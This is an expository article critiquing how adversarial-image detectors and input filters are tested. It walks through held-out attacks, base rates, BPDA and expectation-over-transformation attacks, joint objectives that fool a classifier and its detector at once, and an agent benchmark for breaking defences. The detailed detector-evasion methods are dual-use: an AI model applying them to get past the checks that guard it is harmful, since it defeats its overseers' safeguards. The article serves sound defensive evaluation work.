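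When the search had samples of the attack being tested, it found sequences of image operations for MNIST that scored at least 0.92 against Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and HopSkipJump, so the operations were not the problem.

### Why some attacks leave similar noise

BIM and PGD repeat the FGSM step, so all three tend to raise or lower most pixel values by a similar amount. On MNIST, the genetic search even produced the same string, 111100, for FGSM and PGD.

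JSMA changes about 4% of the pixels, or 31 of the 784 in an MNIST digit. Even if all 31 went from black to white, the average change across the image would be only 0.04, compared with up to 0.3 for FGSM. A filter built to detect widespread noise can easily miss this. Gupta and colleagues observed that FGSM adds speckle around a digit, JSMA extends its borders, Carlini-Wagner wears away its edges and DeepFool hardly changes it.

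When Dasgupta and Gupta used only the noise statistics from their 14 image operations, FGSM images were easy to separate from clean ones, but Carlini-Wagner images overlapped completely with clean ones. Adding brightness statistics made nearly all the attacks separable. Someone building a filter with only FGSM samples would have had no reason to add them.

They also tried 31 single filters against FGSM, BIM, PGD and JSMA, with 250 samples of each. Every detection rate was between 50% and 75%. They conclude that noise filters suit gradient-based attacks and texture filters suit attacks that search for the boundary between labels. Their figures only weakly support this, since they include neither DeepFool nor HopSkipJump, and the five texture filters averaged 60% against FGSM and 58% against JSMA.

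BIM is a repeated version of the attack used to fit the filter, so the BIM scores are weak evidence that the method can stop unknown attacks, although Gupta and colleagues cite them as proof. Filters chosen for JSMA reached 85% accuracy on Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which is better evidence. But the sequences that worked for Carlini-Wagner failed on FGSM.

### Samples that disappear from the test

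The results for subtle attacks also depend on which samples the researchers kept. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so saving the image erases any change smaller than half a step. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner make such small changes that their images often stop fooling the model once saved. Gupta and colleagues discarded the images that no longer fooled the model, as did Dasgupta and Gupta.

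Excluding adversarial images that stop working once saved makes sense if an attacker has to upload a picture file, because those images are then no threat. But an attacker who can send unrounded numbers to the model can still use them, and others can keep adjusting an image until the change survives rounding. The remaining samples probably also have larger perturbations, which makes them easier to detect.

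Gupta and colleagues say that their F1 score for these attacks is above 90% if samples that stop working when saved count as successes for the filter. Suppose an attack produces 100 images, 60 stop working when saved, and the filter catches 20 of the other 40. The combined success rate is 80%, but the filter detects only 50% of the images that still work, and saving the images alone stops 60% of the original 100.

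Both papers also removed images whose perturbations exceeded the budget, which was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in the earlier paper. This is fair for FGSM and PGD, which work within such a limit. JSMA instead limits the number of pixels it changes, and may change each one by far more than 8/255. The JSMA images that pass this check may therefore be unusually mild.

### Newer detectors on held-out attacks

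Detectors published in 2025 and 2026 generalise better than the FGSM sequences did, but most still lose accuracy. In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate 51 measurements from the image alone, mostly of its spatial frequencies and brightness gradients, and give them to a small classifier. They trained it on one of four sets of attacks (FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures) and tested it on the other three. Accuracy was at least 97.8% when the training and test attacks matched. On held-out attacks, the highest average for any version was about 97%, and the lowest single result was 86.2%. The accuracy of an older detector, which examines the internal activity of the classifier under attack, fell from about 98.5% to 85%.

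In the 86.2% case, the detector was trained on Carlini-Wagner and tested on DAmageNet. Its AUC, the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher score than a random clean one, was 99.2%. The detector therefore ranked the images almost perfectly, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Choosing the threshold from clean images, as feature squeezing does, might have avoided some of the errors.

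Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, protect models that match images with text. Their detector measures how strongly an image matches a set of general descriptions, and how much this changes when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. After training on PGD alone, its AUC on four other attacks ranged from 90.1% to 99.8%. The largest drop was for Flow, an attack that warps the image instead of adding noise. On the STL-10 image collection, the AUC for Flow was 99.8% when the detector was trained on Flow, but 90.1% when it was trained on PGD. The best results were mostly for AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, but some of these tests used a simplified version with 20 small steps, which is close to PGD.

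The choice of held-out attacks can make a large difference to a detector's measured performance. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained on FGSM that averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks. Six of the seven held-out attacks are variations on FGSM. On the seventh, TIPIM, the detector's macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for clean and adversarial images) was only 84.4%.

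Kaul and colleagues ran a more varied test of their detector, which rounds each pixel to a nearby prime number using a secret key, then compares the result with the model's internal representation of the image. They trained it on FGSM and PGD, and its accuracy on four other attacks was between 93.5% and 97.5%. They describe it as consistently better than the alternatives, although feature squeezing did slightly better on Square Attack, a query-based method (94.5% against 93.5%). MagNet's accuracy on the four attacks was only 45% to 60%.

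Ben Hmida and Khan report the highest scores, using a detector that examines signals throughout the network. They trained it on white-box attacks and tested it on black-box ones, then did the reverse, and accuracy was between 96.7% and 100%. But they allowed perturbations of up to 0.3 on CIFAR-10, nearly ten times the customary 8/255, and larger perturbations are usually easier to detect. Their percentages are also consistent with a test of only 30 clean and 30 adversarial images per attack.

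Network security researchers have run similar tests on detectors of malicious traffic, with worse results. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested detectors that were limited to flagging 1% of normal traffic as malicious. All of them caught one type of flooding attack missing from their training data, probably because the data still included a related type. One standard method caught only 10% of unseen port scans and 4% of unseen password-guessing attacks. Another detected 88% of unseen botnet traffic in one training run and none in four others that differed only in their random starting point, so the score from a single run can be misleading.

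### Adding filters to cover more attacks

To defend against unknown attacks, Gupta and colleagues use several sequences that suit different types of noise. In a test on all their attacks, accuracy was 80% with one sequence, 90% with three and 98% with six. However, the F1 score with six fell to 90%, which they attribute to false positives.

An accuracy of 98% on a balanced test would give an F1 score of about 98%, not 90%. Either only about a tenth of the test images were adversarial, or the 98% is the share of attacks caught. In the second case, if the test was balanced, the six sequences together must have flagged about 20% of clean images.

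That is roughly what one would expect if the system rejects an image whenever any filter flags it. If each filter wrongly flags 5% of clean images and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a clean image passes all six is 0.95⁶, or 73.5%. The other 26.5% are false alarms:

| Number of filters | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% |
| 6 | 26.5% |
| 40 | 87.1% |

Gupta and colleagues found 40 sequences for 20 types of attack, though they don't propose running all of them on each image. The total share of clean images flagged would be lower if the filters tended to make mistakes on the same images. If their mistakes are independent, keeping the total at 5% with six filters means that each can flag only 0.85% of clean images, and the stricter thresholds this requires miss more attacks.

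Another option is to combine the filters' scores and set one threshold for the result. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) gives evidence that this can work, using detectors that read a model's internal signals. The researchers set each threshold to allow 2% false positives on clean images. A detector that used a single layer of the model caught 87% of images from an attack called M-Attack when fitted to that attack, but only 4% when fitted to an older one. Combining scores from three layers raised the detection rate to 100%, with about 1% false positives on clean images.

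The combined detector was much less reliable when tested with a different kind of clean image. After being fitted to medical images, it caught every M-Attack image in a set of ordinary photographs but also flagged about 95 of the 100 clean ones. The paper's main method, which first breaks the signals into simpler features, flagged about 10 of the clean images. A held-out test should therefore include new kinds of clean images as well as new attacks.

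### When attacks are rare

Clean images caused most of the alarms in the earlier example where 1% of inputs were adversarial, and attacks may be much rarer than that. Suppose that a detector has a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and that one input in 10,000 is adversarial. This is what happens to a million inputs:

| | Adversarial | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 98 | 49,995 |

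Only 98 of the 50,093 alarms, about 0.2%, are real. The same detector would have an F1 score of 0.97 on a balanced test. With the 26.5% false-positive rate of six filters, about one alarm in 2,700 would be real.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives an example from office computer security, using a synthetic dataset. One detector found all 70 cases of insiders misusing their access but raised 12,399 false alarms a day, so only about 0.1% of its alarms were real. Another raised 5.4 false alarms a day but found only 47% of the cases. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some detectors of hijacked AI agents would also produce mostly false alarms if attacks were rare, despite having a high AUC. It credits Axelsson with describing this effect in intrusion detection.

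The rate of one adversarial image in 10,000 is only an assumption, and it would be higher for a system under sustained attack. False alarms also matter less if they trigger a second check instead of a rejection. But at this rate, half the alarms would be real only if the detector flagged no more than about one clean image in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this standard, a builder would have to run it on about 30,000 clean images without a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues used 500 clean images in their FGSM test on MNIST.

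## Testing one filter against an attacker who knows it

A held-out test changes the attack, but the new attack still doesn't account for the filter. A real attacker may well learn about the filter from a paper, a manual or a copy of the software. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of security engineering, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows its whole design. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) cite this rule in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* when they choose not to consider attackers who know the model but not the filter.

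Running PGD on the model with the filter in front of it is not enough to test the filter against an attacker who knows it, because a filter can make PGD fail and still leave the model as vulnerable as before.

### How a filter hides the gradient

A filter that rounds pixel values makes the model's output change in steps. Between steps, a tiny change to the input doesn't affect the output, so the gradient that FGSM and PGD follow is zero. Researchers call this gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient cannot find them.

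Suppose a filter g rounds an image's two pixels, x₁ and x₂, to the nearest 0.25. The model then computes the score 3g(x₁) − 2g(x₂) and outputs class A if it is more than 0.3, and class B otherwise. An image with both pixels at 0.55 gets a score of 0.5. Raising or lowering either pixel by 0.01 doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a direction in which to change the pixels.

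The attacker can get around this by running the real filter to compute the score, but pretending that it changes nothing when computing the gradient. The gradient is then (3, −2). To lower the score, the attacker subtracts 0.1 from the first pixel and adds 0.1 to the second:

| | x₁ | x₂ | After rounding | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5 | A |
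| After the step | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.50, 0.75 | 0 | B |

The filter provides a little protection here, because the attacker needs a step slightly larger than 0.075, when 0.05 would have been enough without it. But someone who relied on the zero gradient would have concluded that no attack was possible.

This technique is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced. In its simplest form, it uses the approximation

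∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

where f is the model. In other words, the attacker filters the image, computes the model's gradient at the filtered image, and applies the resulting change to the unfiltered one. This works because most purifiers try to keep g(x) close to x. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. The attacker also has to keep the real filter in the forward calculation. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both directions, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

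The stand-in can also be something other than "no change". Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 as the pixel gets brighter, and Athalye and colleagues replaced that jump with a gradual slope when computing gradients.

Like rounding, random choices mask the gradient, because they make it different each time. A filter that runs a network many times over can also mask the gradient by making it extremely small or large.

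### Attacking the published filters again

Athalye and colleagues tried their methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers reported robustness to white-box attacks, and none offered a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker. These are the results for four that alter the input:

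| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | Over 60% for the best | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, a purifier with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Guo and colleagues had tested the five image transformations against an attacker who did not know about them. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against colour reduction and JPEG compression. Cropping is random but has a usable gradient, so they averaged the gradient over many random crops. Total variation minimisation and quilting needed both methods. They aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and succeeded every time, using the smallest perturbation budget in Guo and colleagues' paper. They say quilting may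 hold up better if the attacker does not know exactly how it works.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generative model. The attack worked on 45% of MNIST images.

Only the two defences based on adversarial training did as well as their papers had reported. Adding a filter to adversarial training did not improve robustness and could reduce it. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but this fell to 30% under BPDA, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The combined model had trained on a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

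### Fooling a model and its detector together

With a detector in place, the attacker has to meet two conditions at once. Let D(x) be the detector's score and τ the threshold above which it rejects an input. The attacker needs an x′ within the budget for which the model gives a wrong label and D(x′) ≤ τ. One way to search for it is to extend the Carlini-Wagner attack:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · [ℓ(x′) + max(D(x′) − τ, 0)]

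Here ℓ is the original attack's penalty for missing the target label, and c is its constant. The last term is new and falls to zero once the detector accepts the image. If D has no usable gradient, the attacker can use BPDA on it too.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used objectives of this kind against ten defences from seven recent papers. They considered attackers who knew nothing about the detector, who knew everything about it, or who knew its design but had to train their own copy on different data. Six of the defences did much worse than first reported even against the attacker who knew nothing, because the original tests had used weaker attacks.

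When the detector was a neural network, they merged it with the classifier by adding "adversarial" as an extra label. The score for the extra label is (1 + d) times the highest ordinary score, where d is positive if the detector classifies the image as adversarial. Suppose the classifier's scores are 5 for "cat" and 8 for "dog". If d is 0.5, the extra label scores 12 and wins. If d is −0.5, it scores 4 and "dog" wins. An ordinary targeted attack that aims for "dog" on the merged network therefore has to fool both the classifier and the detector.

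The table shows the average L2 distance between the original and altered images. A detector that made attacks harder would push this number up.

| What the detector uses | Dataset | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "adversarial" label added to the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| A separate network that examines the pixels | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| A network attached to a middle layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
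| How typical the final-layer signals are | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement when parts of the network switch off at random | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The attacks on the first two detectors succeeded every time. The fourth detector had some effect on MNIST, where the distance of 3.81 was large enough for people to begin to notice, but none on CIFAR-10, because it scored 80% of the adversarial images as more typical than the originals. The random method did best on CIFAR-10, increasing the distance about fivefold, but the changes were still invisible.

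One of the ten defences was a 3 × 3 average blur, similar to the operations in the filter sequences. Against an attacker who didn't know about it, the blur undid 80% of the weaker Carlini-Wagner examples. But averaging nine pixels works like an extra layer at the front of the network, with an ordinary gradient. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the blur and the network together, the average distance between the original and adversarial images did not increase.

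Another detector worked on MNIST because the edges of a digit image are almost always pure black, and standard attacks leave faint grey marks there. An attacker who knows this can avoid changing those pixels. On CIFAR-10, where images have no such border, the detector found no difference between clean and attacked images. A filter fitted to MNIST attacks may well be detecting the same marks.

Keeping the detector's weights secret made little difference. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a protected model on each half, and used one model to attack the other. For the detector with the extra label, 98% of the attacks transferred, and the average distance was only 4% greater than for unprotected models.

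The first attack on the random method failed because the detector still caught 60% of the images. The detector's uncertainty score was on a very different scale from the classifier's scores, so the attack could not balance them. The researchers then dropped the merged network and looked for images that gave the wrong label on many randomly thinned copies of the network at once. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If the researchers had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

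### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

By 2020, nearly all new papers on defences included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from major conferences to see whether these tests were good enough. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen using only known techniques. They contacted the researchers behind every defence, and all agreed that the attacks worked except one group, which did not reply.

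One of the thirteen is a purifier that keeps only the strongest frequencies in an image, to remove attacks that change a few pixels. Its inventors tested it by attacking the model without the purifier, then checking that the purifier undid the damage. They reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change 55 pixels, although changing 25 can make a person read a different digit. Every step of the purifier has a gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues wrote it as a layer of the network and ran a standard attack on the whole network. Half the successful attacks needed no more than about 15 pixels, the same as for a model with no defence.

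A detector called "The Odds are Odd" adds random noise to an image and checks how much the model's score for each label changes. This exposes ordinary attacks because PGD makes the model unusually confident in the wrong label, while Carlini-Wagner images lie so close to the boundary between labels that a little noise pushes them back across it. The paper reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and its adaptive test did not reveal a way around the detector.

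Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a clean image from another class and altered the input until its label scores matched those of the clean image. The classifier is not too confident about an image made this way, and the image is not too close to the decision boundary. The detector caught 17% of these images. When the attackers also averaged over the noise, it caught none, though it still flagged some clean images by mistake. The detector had recognised traits of images made with PGD and Carlini-Wagner, which an attacker can avoid.

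### What the tests of filter sequences attacked

This applies to the filter sequences the genetic search finds, because the search looks for operations that bring out the noise of particular attacks. Gupta and colleagues tested one sequence (blur, adaptive smoothing and pixellation) using BPDA. Its F1 score against PGD fell from 0.93 to 0.91 on MNIST and from 0.91 to 0.89 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the sequence performs well against adaptive attacks.

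However, the test appears to have used the wrong kind of attack. Gupta and colleagues say that they used the sequence "as a defended model" when they generated the BPDA images. That would suit a purifier, where the attacker searches for an image that the model mislabels after filtering. But their filter only decides whether to reject an image, and the model receives the original. An attacker therefore has to fool the model with the unfiltered image while keeping the filter's measurements in the range for clean images. They describe no attack that takes those measurements into account.

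In the two-pixel example, the same rounding filter can also serve as a detector. It adds up how much rounding changes the two pixels and rejects the image if the total is more than 0.12. The model now receives the original pixels and outputs class A if 3x₁ − 2x₂ is more than 0.3.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Model's score | Class | Change from rounding | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | A | 0.10 | Passes it |
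| Image from the BPDA attack above | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.05 | B | 0.15 | Rejects it |
| Image aimed at the model and detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.28 | B | 0.10 | Passes it |

Someone who tested the detector only with the BPDA image would think it had survived an adaptive attack. The last image defeats the detector with a smaller change to each pixel and gives the same measurement as the clean image.

An attack on a real sequence would use the joint objective, with D as the summary of the difference image and BPDA used for any operation that has no gradient. If the filter also compares histograms, the attacker would add a term for that. Such an attack might be difficult, but a fall of 0.02 in an F1 score is almost no evidence either way. If the test used about 62 attacks, as the held-out tests in the same paper did, the fall amounts to only two or three images.

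In their paper on dual filtering, Dasgupta and Gupta claim that "it is impossible to have an adaptive attack on our defense". They ran no experiment to support this, because they tried to design a BPDA attack but "failed to formulate the attack". Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that their defence makes such attacks harder to design.

They also argue that an adaptive attacker searches for the boundary between the model's classes, not the one between clean and adversarial inputs. But every successful attack Carlini and Wagner aimed at a separate detector searched for both. A BPDA attack on the classifier would indeed be hard to set up here, because the filter doesn't change the classifier's input. The attacker would need to target the filter's measurements and the outlier detectors instead. The rest of their argument depends on picking filters and outlier detectors at random, so testing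 it means testing the whole set.

### Filters designed to resist BPDA

Other researchers have tried to build filters that BPDA can't approximate well. Qiu and colleagues point out that treating the filter as "no change" makes sense only if its output resembles its input, so they looked for filters that change an image a lot without changing the model's label. One of their two designs compresses the image and then randomly drops and moves pixels. They report that fewer than 7% of attacks succeeded, even after 10,000 rounds of BPDA combined with averaging over the random choices.

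Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, use an attack as the filter. Before classifying an image, they run a PGD-style attack on it against a second, simpler model. This adds noise of up to 0.2 per pixel, far more than the 0.031 in a typical attack on CIFAR-10. They also train the main model on these noisy images, so the method is not purely a filter. An attacker using BPDA has to approximate every step of the filter's attack, and the errors build up. BPDA found adversarial examples when the filter's attack used two steps or fewer, but hardly any when it used more than four.

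Both results show only that BPDA fails with a particular stand-in, so adversarial examples may still exist. Qiu and colleagues also tested only targeted attacks, which are harder for the attacker than untargeted ones. Athalye and colleagues recommend that defenders show resistance to untargeted attacks.

Another defence from Xiao and Zheng's group deliberately makes the gradient useless by changing the network itself so that its output jumps with tiny changes to the input. In the group's own tests, a version with adversarial training kept 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of each image, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

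### What a robust detector would imply

One can also judge a detector's results without attacking it. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the difficulty of detecting adversarial examples is closely linked to the difficulty of labelling them correctly, although people often assume that detection is easier.

Call a model with a detector robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. The requirement to accept x rules out a detector that rejects everything. Tramèr shows how to turn this system into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the new classifier does the following:

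1. Run the original system on x̂. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If there are none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. Then x is within ε/2 of x̂, and the system accepts x, so the search always finds an image. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the system never accepts an image in that range with a wrong label, so the new classifier's answer is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

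Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can serve as a detector at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of one it labels differently.

Searching every nearby image is not feasible for a real network, so nobody can use this to build a practical classifier, but it is useful for checking whether a detector's reported accuracy is plausible. Suppose a paper reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. If so, a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists and needs no extra training data. When Tramèr wrote, the best known figure at 4/255 without extra data was about 79%. He checked 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 implied a classifier far better than any known one, though none of the papers mentioned this.

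The same check is possible for dual filtering. In a comparison with other methods, Dasgupta and Gupta report 94% accuracy at detecting Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10. On a balanced test, the rates of missed attacks and false alarms would then add up to 12%. If the model also mislabelled 5% of clean images, and no attack could do better than these, robust accuracy would be at least 83% at 8/255. That implies a classifier with 83% robust accuracy at 4/255, which would have been a record, so it is much more likely that a better attack exists.

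This kind of argument cannot prove that a detector fails. Detection could still be easier than classification in practice, because the proof ignores how much computation the search takes. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to gain robustness by using more computation in this way, and that the limit on robust classifiers seems to be a shortage of data.

### Signs of a weak test

An attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender would have to show that none does. Since that is rarely possible, a reader has to judge how hard the defender tried. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

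| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| An unlimited budget does not lead to 100% success | With no limit, the attacker could swap the input for a completely different one |
| A much larger budget does not increase success | Every change allowed by the smaller budget is still available |
| A single-step attack beats a repeated one | The repeated attack has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker can do everything that the black-box attacker can |
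| Random changes find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | The gradient is not pointing in a useful direction |

Tramèr and colleagues found several of these in published papers. One defence, which combines several networks, had nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that budget, an attacker can turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier could do much better than guessing. The paper proposing the defence had presented this result as evidence against gradient masking. After Tramèr and colleagues removed a numerically unstable step, the defence's accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from 57% to under 5%.

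A detector for altered speech recordings had withstood some attacks that had no limit on how much they could change the sound. Tramèr and colleagues then wrote their own version of nearly the same attack, and it succeeded every time. The median change to the sound was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for a system without the detector.

An adaptive attack should also do much better than one that ignores the defence. If it doesn't, the attacker is probably not making good use of what they know. The small fall in F1 that Gupta and colleagues report is therefore a warning sign.

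Many weak tests stop too early. Another defence that combines several networks had a reported accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, based on attacks with only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, to 10% with 250, and to 7% when they ran the attack three times on each image. A different type of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack reduced it to zero. The original paper had used several attacks, but BIM, PGD and BIM with momentum are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too.

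Reporting each attack's results separately can also hide a weakness. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 6 out of ten, and another on images 5 to 10. Each leaves the model with 40% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both will succeed on all ten images. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best on it.

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting a detector's detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, not just its accuracy. They also recommend testing on more than MNIST and publishing the code. They tested ten defences and had to rebuild seven from their descriptions because the code was not available.

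### Getting AI agents to do the testing

Testing a filter this way takes skilled work, and no single attack would have broken all thirteen of the defences from 2020. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one must be tuned to its target. An AI agent that can read a defence's code and write an attack for it might be able to automate that tuning.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well AI agents can break defences against adversarial examples. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as simplified exercises, but only 13% of those taken from real research code. With a stronger language model, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current agents would probably do better. Someone building a filter could already use an agent to look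 for obvious weaknesses, but an agent's failure to break the filter needs the same scrutiny as a person's.

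## Testing a set of filters, or one picked at random

An attacker who knows which filter is in use can design an attack to get past it, so some defenders use many filters and pick among them at random. Of the 40 filter sequences that Gupta and colleagues found, 20 work against at least two types of attack. They propose grouping the sequences into sets that cover every attack, then choosing a set at random for each input. They estimate there are over 50,000 possible sets, so an attacker has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of guessing the one in use. When they tried this on all their attack samples, accuracy was 97% and the F1 score was 93%.

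They have some evidence for the idea. They built a BPDA attack against one sequence of filters, and other sequences easily detected the resulting images. An attacker who targets a single sequence and hopes the defender picks it will therefore usually fail.

### Aiming at every filter at once

The attacker doesn't need to guess, because one image can get past many filters. To find such an image, they can use expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging that Athalye and colleagues applied to random crops. If the defender picks one purifier at random, the attacker looks for an x′ within the budget that maximises

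w₁ · J(f(g₁(x′)), y) + w₂ · J(f(g₂(x′)), y) + … + wₙ · J(f(gₙ(x′)), y)

Here g₁ to gₙ are the filters, wᵢ is the probability that the defender picks filter i, and J is the loss of the model f. For a finite list of filters, the sum gives the exact average. When there are too many random choices to list, the attacker estimates the average from a few samples at each step.

Gupta and colleagues' sequences are detectors, so the attacker would fool the model once and add a penalty for each detector:

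minimise ℓ(x′) + c · [w₁ · max(D₁(x′) − τ₁, 0) + … + wₙ · max(Dₙ(x′) − τₙ, 0)]

This is the joint objective for one detector with more terms. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Run the model and all the filters on the current image.
2. Add up the penalties, which are zero for every filter that the image already passes.
3. Compute the gradient of the total, using BPDA for operations that have none.
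4. Change the image slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeat.

Suppose each set contains 4 of the 40 sequences, which gives 91,390 possible sets, and the system rejects an image if any of the four sequences flags it. Each sequence belongs to a tenth of the sets, so all the weights are equal. The attacker needs only 40 penalties, one for each sequence, rather than one for each set.

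The attack can be useful even if it doesn't beat every sequence. An image that passes 30 of the 40 passes 27,405 of the sets, or 30%. If the attacker can submit it five times and the defender picks a new set each time, it gets through at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. In general, an image with a chance q of passing gets through at least once in k independent tries with probability

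1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Sequences the image passes | Chance of passing a random set of 4 | At least once in 5 tries | At least once in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 40 | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| 10 of 40 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 20 of 40 | 5.3% | 24% | 93% |
| 30 of 40 | 30% | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| 35 of 40 | 57% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The guessing argument applies only to the first row, where the image gets past the four sequences in one set and every other sequence would catch it. Gupta and colleagues' own estimate is much less favourable than 1 in 50,000. They say their defence can work with 80% accuracy against BPDA attacks. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, an attacker would have an 89% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries.

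Gupta and colleagues did not test how many of the 40 sequences one image can pass within the budget, because their adaptive attack targeted only one sequence.

### What the large numbers count

Gupta and colleagues also calculate that a search would have to cover 24,684,612 sequences, but this figure is 1⁸ + 2⁸ + … + 8⁸, which swaps the base and the exponent. Four operations in sequences of one to eight steps give 4 + 4² + … + 4⁸, or 87,380. Even that is too high if one of the four operations is "do nothing", as in their code for MNIST, because only 9,840 of the sequences would then do anything different from one another.

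These figures show how much work it would take the defender to try every sequence, not how secure the defence is, since the attacker only has to deal with the sequences in use. A large number of possibilities protects a password because a guess that is nearly right still fails. But an adversarial image that still works after one blur will often work after a slightly stronger one too.

In dual filtering, Dasgupta and Gupta use sequences of at least six filters, drawn without repeats from a set of 17. This allows about 970 trillion sequences, far too many to list. But an attacker who tries an image on 100 random sequences can estimate how often it passes to within about 10 percentage points, and this margin is the same for a thousand sequences or a trillion.

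### Combining weak defences

Running several defences on every input is another way to use a set. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether a combination of weak defences is strong. They attacked three:

- Feature squeezing, with colour reduction and a median blur as the squeezers.
- A set of 21 classifiers for MNIST, one trained on all ten digits and 20 "specialists" trained on groups of digits. The system has low confidence in a label when they disagree.
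- Three detectors that their inventors had not designed to work together. The system rejects an image if any one of them flags it.

Against the classifiers, they added up the losses of all the networks that could give the target label. Against the detectors, they used the highest of the three scores, because an image passes only if that score is below the threshold. The table shows the average L2 size of the changes they needed:

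| Combination | Dataset | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| 21 classifiers | MNIST | 1.38 | Not given | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | Not given | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and the 21 classifiers succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing gave the attacked images a lower average suspicion score (0.168) than the originals (0.225).

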